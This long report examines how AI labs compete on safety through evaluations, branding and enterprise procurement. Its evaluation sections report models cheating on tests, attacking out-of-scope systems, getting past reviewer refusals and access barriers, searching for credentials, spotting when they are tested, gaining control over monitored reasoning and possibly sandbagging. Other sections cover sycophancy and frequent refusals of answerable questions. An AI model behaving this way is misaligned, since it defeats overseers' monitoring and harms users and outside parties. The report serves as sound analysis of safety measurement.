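In the most direct comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong.

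Both labs published findings favorable to a competitor, which makes the exercise more credible than most safety comparisons, but it did not produce a ranking. OpenAI cautioned that the comparisons were not exactly like for like, partly because each lab knew its own models better. Neither lab cited the other's safety tests when launching Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Shared testing tools are more widespread than shared scores. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, along with results for 14 models from several labs. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri on Astra but wrote its own scenarios, so its results can't be compared with Anthropic's. Other companies also publish comparisons. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, by the security vendor Endor Labs, reports no confirmed cheating by Astra on a coding test, compared with 17 cases for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Opus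 5. Each lab's models ran in that lab's own coding software, which may explain part of the gap.

No safety score has become standard across labs the way the main coding and science benchmarks have. Scores for resistance to prompt injection have come closest, probably because outsiders can clearly define a successful attack and because the victim is usually the customer.

### Labs choose their own tests

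A lab can lead with whichever test shows the largest improvement. Astra's system card contains several measures of whether a model stays within its limits, and the improvement varies widely between them.

| What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Persistence after a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
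| Unintended outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, points out that the largest improvements came on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident. It suggests that OpenAI may have fixed particular symptoms without changing the underlying tendency. OpenAI replies that it built no training exercises to target the honeypot test, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions generally. The reviewer and warning tests did not exist until after Astra's training. These facts make it unlikely that OpenAI deliberately trained Astra to pass the tests, but they don't show how far the improvement extends.

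The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's score for exceeding its scope can therefore be 0% or 12%, depending on who writes the scenario and how clearly the instructions state the limits. Sol's score also varies. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cybersecurity tests, where cheating meant taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Every other model the institute tested also tried to cheat at least occasionally.

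Labs do publish results that count against them. OpenAI's system card includes the institute's results, and also reports that Astra triggered more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Another regression, which may matter more in the long run, is that Astra has more control over its written reasoning. This makes it harder to supervise, because OpenAI relies partly on reading that reasoning to catch misbehavior. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if a model secretly underperformed on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

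Anthropic has been similarly open. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the system card, Anthropic's audit found slightly more misaligned behavior in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, but less than in Mythos 5. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It said changes to the standing instructions in its own Claude app had largely fixed the problem. Businesses that use the model through the API write their own instructions, so they could not count on the same fix.

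These disclosures make it harder to accuse the labs of hiding bad results, but the labs still decide where each result appears. OpenAI's launch post mentions the decline in monitorability in a paragraph without a figure, while the honeypot score appears in the introduction.

### Models may recognize a test

Astra's written reasoning included suspicion of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's tests, the rate reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the few days it had for testing, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

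The LessWrong commentary on Astra's card goes further and treats the zero on the honeypot test as a warning sign. Earlier models misbehaved even when they were almost certain to be caught, which at least let developers see the problem. A model that suddenly never does so may have learned to recognize when it is being watched. On this view, a drop of 50% to 75% would have been more reassuring. Isaac King, a critic quoted there, objects that this reasoning would turn any result into bad news. He has a point, because the test is uninformative if high, middling and zero rates all count against a model. Preferring a moderate drop avoids that flaw, but a lab that had truly solved the problem would still get no credit for it.

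As a partial check, OpenAI removed every coding task in which either model had written that it was suspicious. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check would miss any suspicion a model didn't write down, and Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

A model that recognizes a test does not always score better, either. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes attacked anyway. It may have attacked because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. Test awareness therefore makes a score less informative, without showing whether the true rate is higher or lower than the measured one.

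### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues gave each of many language models a single capability score based on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed it. Several followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A lab could therefore build a more capable model and advertise its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models did worse because they knew more that could help an attacker.

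Later results show that a test can measure false statements separately from capability if it distinguishes wrong answers from unanswered questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argued that grading models only on correct answers rewards guessing. OpenAI illustrated the point with two models of similar accuracy, which answered 22% and 24% of a set of factual questions correctly. The first declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% wrong, while the second almost never declined and got 75% wrong, almost three times as many.

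The newer alignment scores do not simply follow capability either. In the September 22 rerun of the honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of cases, while the less powerful GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 19.7%. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's audit, even though Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Resistance to prompt injection may depend more on general ability, because a more capable model should be better at spotting a trick. That possibility makes the score weaker evidence of a lab's specific effort on safety, but customers have little reason to care whether safety work or general progress keeps their files private.

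## Safety as a brand, and how users respond

Few customers read system cards, so most of what they believe about a lab's safety comes from its reputation. Anthropic has worked hardest to build such a reputation. It had a safety team before it had a product, and its leaders say that selling safe models will push other labs to make theirs safer, which they call a "race to the top". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete".

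### The race-to-the-top argument

In this argument, a lab takes unusual care over safety and still builds a leading model, which shows that such care doesn't ruin a business. Customers who value safety choose that lab, skilled researchers prefer to work there, and regulators can point to it as evidence that stricter practices are feasible. These pressures lead rivals to adopt similar practices. Eventually the practices become an industry standard or a law, which also binds the labs that didn't want them.

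TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the way the company competes in the market to lead to this race. A careful lab with no customers would put no pressure on other labs, so the argument also gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly.

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes "reliable, trustworthy, and secure systems" as a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees". That is probably true where failures hurt the buyer. But Anthropic also wants competition between labs to reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and most of that harm would fall on people other than the buyer. Competition could therefore make models more reliable without making catastrophes less likely.

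*Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that competition produces some improvements. Customers complain when a model is untrustworthy, and once one lab finds a fix, its rivals must hurry to find their own. But the essay argues that this pressure doesn't ensure that every lab acts safely. A race can raise the average standard of safety and still leave one lab careless, and for some dangers one careless lab is enough to cause harm. The essay concludes that regulation is also needed.

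### What rivals copied

The usual example of copying is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which the company promised stricter safeguards as its models reached set levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require published safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

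Under its original policy, Anthropic would stop developing or releasing a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan had hoped that rivals would adopt similar measures, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Many published lengthy reports on how they would reduce risks, but none made the same overt promise to pause. A lab that pauses could lose its place in the market, which is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a report.

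Copying was also slow. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, as the LessWrong essay points out. The timing suggests that governments had more to do with it than customers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, and Meta published its own in February 2025, days before the Paris meeting. None of the examples Anthropic gives involves customers choosing it for its policy and so forcing a rival to respond.

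In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its new policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic argued less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that the company would now hold back a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead. Kaplan denied that this was a surrender to market incentives. But the revision is based on the assumption that care and commercial success conflict at some point, whereas the race-to-the-top argument is that they support each other.

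Williams and Freund worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the revision, asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards, and it promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost was comparable. If other labs made the same promise, an improvement at one would spread to the rest, whatever customers wanted.

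By September Amodei was asking for more than imitation. He published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI echoed the call. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a few days later he told a business conference that Anthropic should improve its own practices and then "organize the rest of the industry" around common standards. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. This approach relies on agreement among rivals rather than competition between them, and labs need such agreement most where customers don't reward a lab for being careful.

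### Three campaigns

Airlines rarely mention safety in their advertising, but AI labs have built whole campaigns on trust, danger and alignment. Anthropic ran the most expensive one after OpenAI announced that ads were coming to ChatGPT. It aired during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, on February 8, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic spent millions of dollars on satirical spots titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Each ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

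Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argued that someone who asks Claude about running shoes or mortgages should get an answer from a system whose only incentive is to help. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", according to Goldman's *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026).

Anthropic's promise not to show ads concerns conflicts of interest, which makes it closer to privacy and reliability than to alignment or misuse. It is also much easier to check, since anyone can see whether a chatbot shows ads, though it is harder to tell whether ads influence the answers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* notes that the company left open the possibility of revisiting the decision.

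Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group, saying the model was too dangerous for the public, mainly because of its hacking ability. The announcement presented Anthropic as a company that would turn away customers for the sake of safety.

OpenAI's campaign was more defensive because the company was trying to repair its reputation for safety, while Anthropic had been building one since its founding. After the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever" in a television interview and said that reaching this standard was why the release had taken a while, as Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports. His claim was more modest than the launch post's, which called Astra the most aligned model in the world, because he compared it only with OpenAI's earlier models.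 The interviewer also pressed him about the Hugging Face break-in, and Republican attorneys general had by then warned him to preserve records for an investigation.

### Selling fewer restrictions

xAI has sold the opposite attribute. When it introduced Grok in November 2023, it promised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. In 2025 it used the same word for a mode that made racier images and videos. In January 2026 users got Grok to produce sexualized pictures of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service, and xAI restricted the feature.

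Permissiveness is easy to sell because a customer can test it in a minute by asking for something that another chatbot refused. The harm may fall on other people, such as the women and children in those pictures. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* reports that Grok was well ahead of Claude in app downloads in January 2026, the month of the scandal. Grok's lead shows that a chatbot could attract users without a reputation for caution, and that Anthropic's reputation for caution had not yet attracted many. It doesn't prove that users wanted fewer restrictions, because Musk's social network, X, gives Grok a large audience that Claude lacks.

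OpenAI has also promoted looser rules. Altman wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. A year later he was advertising alignment. The two messages appeal to different wishes among users, but they are compatible because a model can respect its user's intentions and still write erotica.

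### The dispute over warnings as marketing

Critics have long accused Anthropic of frightening people to sell its models. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathizes with these critics, noting that Anthropic began selling a version of Mythos to the public only two months after calling it too dangerous. A warning about a model's power also advertises that power, and a waiting period can make people more eager to buy.

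Thompson doesn't think the danger was invented. He found that Fable made other leading models "feel small and dumb", and he accepts that Mythos may be better at finding and exploiting security flaws, which would justify the cautious release. He wants to explain why a company with these fears released Fable at all. He also asks why it resisted when the US government suspended access in June over a jailbreak, since the government was doing what Anthropic claimed to want.

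Thompson's explanation starts with the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that developers of cheaper open models, mainly in China, soon imitate. If models become interchangeable, the profits will go to other companies in the value chain, and in the long run to whichever company deals directly with users. A lab facing this has a strong reason to release its best model and keep its customers. Thompson thinks Anthropic differs from other labs because its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business" and even to challenge the government. An employee who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead can see each new contract as part of the company's mission.

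Unlike the cynics' argument, Thompson's doesn't depend on Anthropic being insincere. This makes it stronger, because years of consistent warnings from the founders are hard to explain as a sales tactic, but also harder to test. Anthropic would behave much the same whether it is right that a careful lab must stay at the frontier to have any influence or has talked itself into believing this because it is convenient. One difference would be whether it ever gave up a lead for safety. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to do so once it has the most capable AI it can control, but expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by then.

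Anthropic responds to the general charge by saying it is trying to find out what the dangers are. Amodei told TIME that this is "an empirical question", and that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. The company said the June jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Its position is consistent if the model is dangerous only when someone breaks most of its safeguards. But after giving such strong warnings in April, Anthropic was poorly placed to persuade officials in June that there was little to worry about.

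The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale in November gives some evidence about motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that no insurer could cover the harm from a major AI incident. These warnings are weak evidence of motive either way, because a company that hides a known risk from investors risks being sued. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility.

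Mowshowitz read the document closely and complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, downplayed the danger and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If the warnings were mainly meant to raise Anthropic's value, the company would have had little reason to soften them for the people about to buy its shares. The Hugging Face break-in also confirmed part of the warning, so it was reasonable to fear what such models can do, whether or not that fear helped sales.

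Some of the people who know most about AI risk have turned against Anthropic's safety brand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. These critics object to what Anthropic is racing to build, which a customer may never notice. They can see a lab's plans as more dangerous than a competitor's even if its current products are safer. CA23, for example, shares much of the worry but still considers Claude models obviously better behaved in ordinary use than OpenAI's.

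### What users did

The clearest figures come from the Super Bowl campaign. According to Appfigures, Claude's downloads were 211% higher in the week of the game than in mid-January. Over the same period, ChatGPT's fell by 2%, Gemini's by 12% and Grok's by 15%. Appfigures concluded that the promise of no ads had appealed to consumers.

Other data point in the same direction but show a smaller effect. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* cites BNP Paribas bank figures showing that daily active users rose by 11% for Claude after the game, 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini. A burst of new downloads adds only a little to an app's existing daily users, so the two sets of figures can both be right. The same number of new users is also a larger percentage increase for a smaller product. If ChatGPT had more than about four times as many daily users as Claude, its 2.7% increase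 added more people than Claude's 11%. ChatGPT had 56 million downloads in January, and Appfigures described Claude as tiny in comparison.

All three companies advertised during the game, so airtime alone doesn't explain why Claude grew fastest. But Claude was also the least known of the three and had the most to gain from being seen. Anthropic had also released a new flagship model, Claude Opus 4.6, three days before the game, within the four weeks that Appfigures measured. And viewers who responded to the message were choosing a chatbot without ads, so their response is weak evidence of how much they would value one that is harder to misuse.

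The next surge came at the end of February, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Atlas Daily reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. Sensor Tower, an app-analytics company, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from one day to the next. But uninstalls are normally rare, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

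Some of these users were surely responding to safety, since Anthropic had refused uses that it considered dangerous. Many also had political reasons. A boycott called QuitGPT had begun weeks earlier, partly over a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting President Trump. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, installing it became an easy way to take a side. On February 24, only days before Claude reached the top of the chart, Anthropic had weakened its best-known safety commitment by dropping its promise to pause. That timing suggests that the new users were following the public fight rather than Anthropic's safety policy.

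Revenue is a poor guide to how much this mattered. Goldman reported in early March that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $19 billion, up about $5 billion, or 36%, in two weeks. At $20 a month, that increase would require some 21 million new individual subscribers, so businesses must account for most of it. Goldman attributed Anthropic's rise partly to demand for its coding models. Gizmodo credited both the Super Bowl ads and the Pentagon dispute with widening Anthropic's user base, but added that web developers had long favored the company's tools.

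Download charts rank apps by new downloads, so they don't show how many users stayed. Anthropic's later results suggest that goodwill did not protect it when rivals improved. The company was no less outspoken about safety in the third quarter than before, but Mowshowitz considered its 45% revenue growth disappointing by its own standards. He blamed temporary problems with model quality, Fable's data-retention terms and an impressive new competitor, GPT-6 Astra.

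Users reacted at least as strongly to losing a personality they liked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. GPT-4o was known for being warm and agreeable, sometimes dangerously so. In April OpenAI had withdrawn an update to it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Yet many users protested that they had lost a friend or creative partner, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon promised to make GPT-5 warmer.

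The protest shows that an attribute can be both a risk and a reason to stay, though it wasn't a protest against safety, since OpenAI had not removed GPT-4o as a safety measure. A chatbot that agrees with everything may harm a user in distress, but each agreeable answer is pleasant at the time, and the user may not connect the harm with the chatbot's constant agreement. The group was vocal but small. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since most people on the free version could not.

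### Stated concern and actual choice

People express far more concern about AI safety than their choice of chatbot suggests. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Yet most chatbot users used ChatGPT, and in early 2026 Claude, made by Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, had fewer downloads than ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity.

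The concern may be sincere despite this gap. A rule would bind every lab, while one person who switches to Claude gives up a familiar product and barely changes the risk of a catastrophe. Someone can sensibly vote for the rule and keep using ChatGPT. The same person might switch at once over ads or a leak of private conversations, because they would benefit directly from switching.

Real events can't easily separate these motives, because each event changed several things at once. An experiment could separate them by offering randomly chosen users the same chatbot with different safety ratings and prices. Participants would need to spend their own money, since people can say in a survey that they prefer safety without paying for it. The experiment would also need separate ratings for how well the chatbot protects its user and how well it protects other people. Otherwise, researchers might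 mistake willingness to pay for privacy for willingness to pay for alignment.

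## What companies require when they buy AI

Individual users rarely explain why they chose a chatbot, but large companies put their requirements in writing. They send suppliers questionnaires, negotiate contracts and often score competing offers. These documents show which kinds of safety a company insists on and at what stage of a purchase each one matters.

A full purchase has about six steps. The company draws up a shortlist, sends out a security and privacy questionnaire, agrees on legal terms, runs a pilot, negotiates a price and later decides whether to renew. Many purchases skip some of these. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 US decision-makers and estimated that 27% of company spending on AI applications starts with individual users outside central purchasing, almost four times the share for ordinary software.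 The share may be close to 40% if it includes employees who pay for tools such as ChatGPT themselves. When employees adopt a tool this way, any safety review comes after people already depend on it. Tully and his colleagues work for Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic.

### Where safety can win or lose the sale

Companies usually judge a model first by how well it does the job. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* reports that companies increasingly use public benchmarks as a first filter. Labs have no standard safety score, so buyers can't filter by safety in the same way.

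At this step, buyers mostly use security to exclude suppliers, and a buyer who excludes a supplier because of its home country won't look at its safety tests. Menlo Ventures (2025) reports that companies are reluctant to use APIs from Chinese developers, even though those developers produce many of the best open models. Gartner (2025), a research firm, surveyed 2,501 technology executives about their suppliers in general, and half of those outside the United States expected regional factors to change which suppliers they work with or how they work with them.

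A supplier is most likely to lose a sale over safety at the questionnaire step, where a bad answer can end the process. A good answer only takes the supplier to the next step, though it may do so sooner. In *AI Vendor Race*, a research note for Gartner, Lee (2026) advises technology companies to build controls into their AI products because these shorten the sales cycle. A faster sale is worth money even if the buyer doesn't prefer the safer product. Few sellers seem to see the opportunity, since Lee also reports that technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities.

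Contract terms make the supplier's answers binding. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a working document for public bodies, but an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls them an increasingly reliable guide for private contracts too. The clauses require the supplier to destroy the buyer's data on request and to prove it did so if the buyer asks. The buyer can order an audit once a year and publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects in time is in default.

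The supplier must also cover claims that outsiders bring against the buyer over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". A claim from someone whose computers the AI had damaged might not qualify. A lab's safeguards can also obstruct a deal at this step. Anthropic wanted to keep data to police misuse, which conflicted with customers' demands for zero data retention.

In the pilot, employees try the model on real work. "It's hard to pick without really trialing things," one executive told Wang and colleagues. Reliability can win the sale because employees notice wrong answers, but they are much less likely to see rare failures. If a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000, a pilot of 500 tasks has a 61% chance of having no such failure. If a safeguard blocks one harmless request in 50, employees will almost certainly see it happen in the same pilot.

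Suppliers that reach the price negotiation have already met the buyer's minimum requirements. Price now matters more than it did when models differed widely. One executive said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". In July 2026 the accounting firm EY (2026) reported that most of the senior leaders it surveyed were reconsidering their approach because of token costs.

The EU clauses make it hard for suppliers to charge extra for safety. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier gets no additional fee for complying. It can raise its overall price to cover the work, but it risks losing to a cheaper rival that also complies.

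At renewal, the existing supplier has a large advantage. Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders between June 30 and July 10, 2025, and found that only 11% had switched supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had not changed models at all. A serious incident could lead a buyer not to renew. If there hasn't been one, the buyer has some direct experience with the current model but none with a rival's, however well the rival did in published safety tests.

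Established software companies also benefit from familiarity. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, another Andreessen Horowitz report, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. 65% preferred an established supplier's product when one was available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. "Trust" here probably has more to do with a long business relationship than with a model's alignment.

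### What the questionnaires ask

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes cloud security standards, has written a questionnaire for AI suppliers. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) asks whether they follow a list of controls (required policies or technical measures) and has them justify their answers with evidence. A sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" The list draws on several existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025).

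The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explain how an auditor should check each control. One control reads, in full, "Establish security boundaries for agents." An agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. The auditor looks at how the model refuses requests and how the supplier filters the model's output. Another control requires suppliers to screen what goes into a model for "adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour".

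Under the guidelines, auditors should also look for outside certificates, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. This certificate shows that a lab has procedures for handling AI risks, but not how often its model obeys an instruction hidden in an email. Two labs with very different models could both hold one, so buyers can reasonably make it a minimum requirement, but it does little to help them choose between labs that meet it.

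Banks and insurers can use the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, through which financial companies share information about cyber threats. Staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard helped write it. The buyer first rates its own planned use on five points, including whether it involves confidential data. The highest of the five ratings determines how many questions the supplier is asked. A research experiment needs only the basic set, while a tool that writes to customers needs the longest. The guide says the answers "do not yield a risk rating", and each buyer decides which answers are acceptable.

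The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* do the most to protect people who are not party to the contract. The supplier must assess risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the staff who oversee the system must be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. But the clauses leave the required level of accuracy for the parties to fill in, in a blank annex, and let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also include a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

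The table groups 31 headings from these documents by the kind of safety each mainly serves. Seventeen are Cloud Security Alliance controls, six on audits and eleven on application security. Another seven are FS-ISAC's categories of question, and the last seven are the EU clauses' requirements for the system itself.

| Main purpose | Headings | Example | Source of example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | "Model training, validation, and maintenance" | FS-ISAC |
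| Security and privacy | 11 | "Data privacy, retention, and deletion" | FS-ISAC |
| Protection of vulnerable users | 0 | None | None |
| Prevention of misuse | 0 | None | None |
| Alignment | 3 | "Human oversight" | European Commission |
| General management, law and record-keeping | 13 | "Independent Assessments" | Cloud Security Alliance |

Three of the 31 headings concern alignment: human oversight in the EU clauses, and the Cloud Security Alliance's controls on agents and on model output. The output control counts as alignment because auditors must check for "excessive or malicious agency", which roughly means a model doing more than anyone asked. All three would also help against ordinary errors or outside attackers.

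No heading is mainly about catastrophic misuse, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, though the controls on input and output would catch some dangerous requests. The EU clauses require suppliers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but they define it as any predictable use outside the system's intended purpose. That would include an official relying on a translation tool to decide an asylum claim.

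Some headings could reasonably go in another row, and the Cloud Security Alliance has many other controls. But moving a few headings would not change the finding that the documents mostly protect the buyer. A bank is liable for a leak of its customers' records, but not for a pathogen that a stranger designs with the same model.

### Pass mark or weight

A company can use answers to safety questions either to eliminate suppliers or to rank them, and the two methods reward suppliers very differently. In an invented example, a company scores three suppliers from 0 to 100 on performance and price, with cheaper offers scoring higher on price. Performance counts for 60% of the total and price for 40%. The company could include safety either by requiring a safety score of at least 60 or by giving safety a weight of 20%, which leaves 48% for performance and 32% for price.

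| Vendor | Performance | Price | Safety | Total without safety | With a pass mark of 60 | With a 20% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 65 | 82 | 82 (wins) | 78.6 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 95 | 79 | 79 | 82.2 (wins) |
| C | 70 | 95 | 50 | 80 | Eliminated | 74.0 |

Vendor A wins whether the company ignores safety or sets a pass mark for it. The winner changes only when safety has a weight. With the pass mark, B's safety score of 95 helps it no more than a 60 would. With the 20% weight, ten more points for safety add two points to a vendor's total, about as much as four more points for performance.

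B wins even if the weight on safety is less than 20%, as long as it is above about 9%. If *w* is that weight, A's total is 82(1 − *w*) + 65*w* and B's is 79(1 − *w*) + 95*w*, and the two are equal when *w* is 1/11. A weight this small is enough because A leads by only three points on everything else.

A pass mark can also change the winner, but only by eliminating the leader. If the company had required 70, A would have failed and B would have won. The mark of 60 also weakens the company's bargaining position with A, because it removes C, the cheapest vendor.

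Companies seldom publish their scoring sheets, so it is hard to know how many give safety a weight. Questionnaires with yes-or-no answers suit a pass-or-fail test, but a company can also award points for each answer. FS-ISAC's guide allows either method because it leaves the rating to each institution.

### What buyers say in surveys

The best independent evidence comes from Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). The polling company surveyed 3,003 US business decision-makers on July 21–24, 2026, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees. It asked which of 12 factors were "very important" in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. Of the respondents at these largest companies, 78% chose output accuracy and quality, 75% chose security, privacy and data handling, and 73% chose legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost came eighth, at 52%.

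These answers can't show whether a factor is a minimum requirement or a reason to choose one qualified supplier over another. A buyer who rules out every insecure supplier and then picks the most accurate one would rate both security and accuracy as very important, and so would a buyer who pays more for extra security.

Morning Consult's question about past behavior is more useful. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and 22% gave lower total cost. At companies with 1,000 to 4,999 employees, quality and security tied at 65%, and cost was at 28%. So security seems to influence what companies do with AI about as much as quality does.

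But companies can change their setup without leaving a supplier. Of the largest companies, 44% had added a platform and only 5% had reduced the number they used. A company worried about staff pasting confidential files into free chatbots might buy an approved chatbot and truthfully give security as the reason, without having compared two labs' safety.

Cost ranks surprisingly low in this survey, given EY's findings about token costs from the same month. Both results can be true if companies choose a supplier for quality and security, then try to control the bill by using its models less or moving simple tasks to a cheaper model. In *Enterprise AI for SMBs*, Morning Consult found that small and midsize companies also look for trust and security, but the main obstacles to buying were fear of commitment (28%), unclear prices (27%) and doubts about integration (21%).

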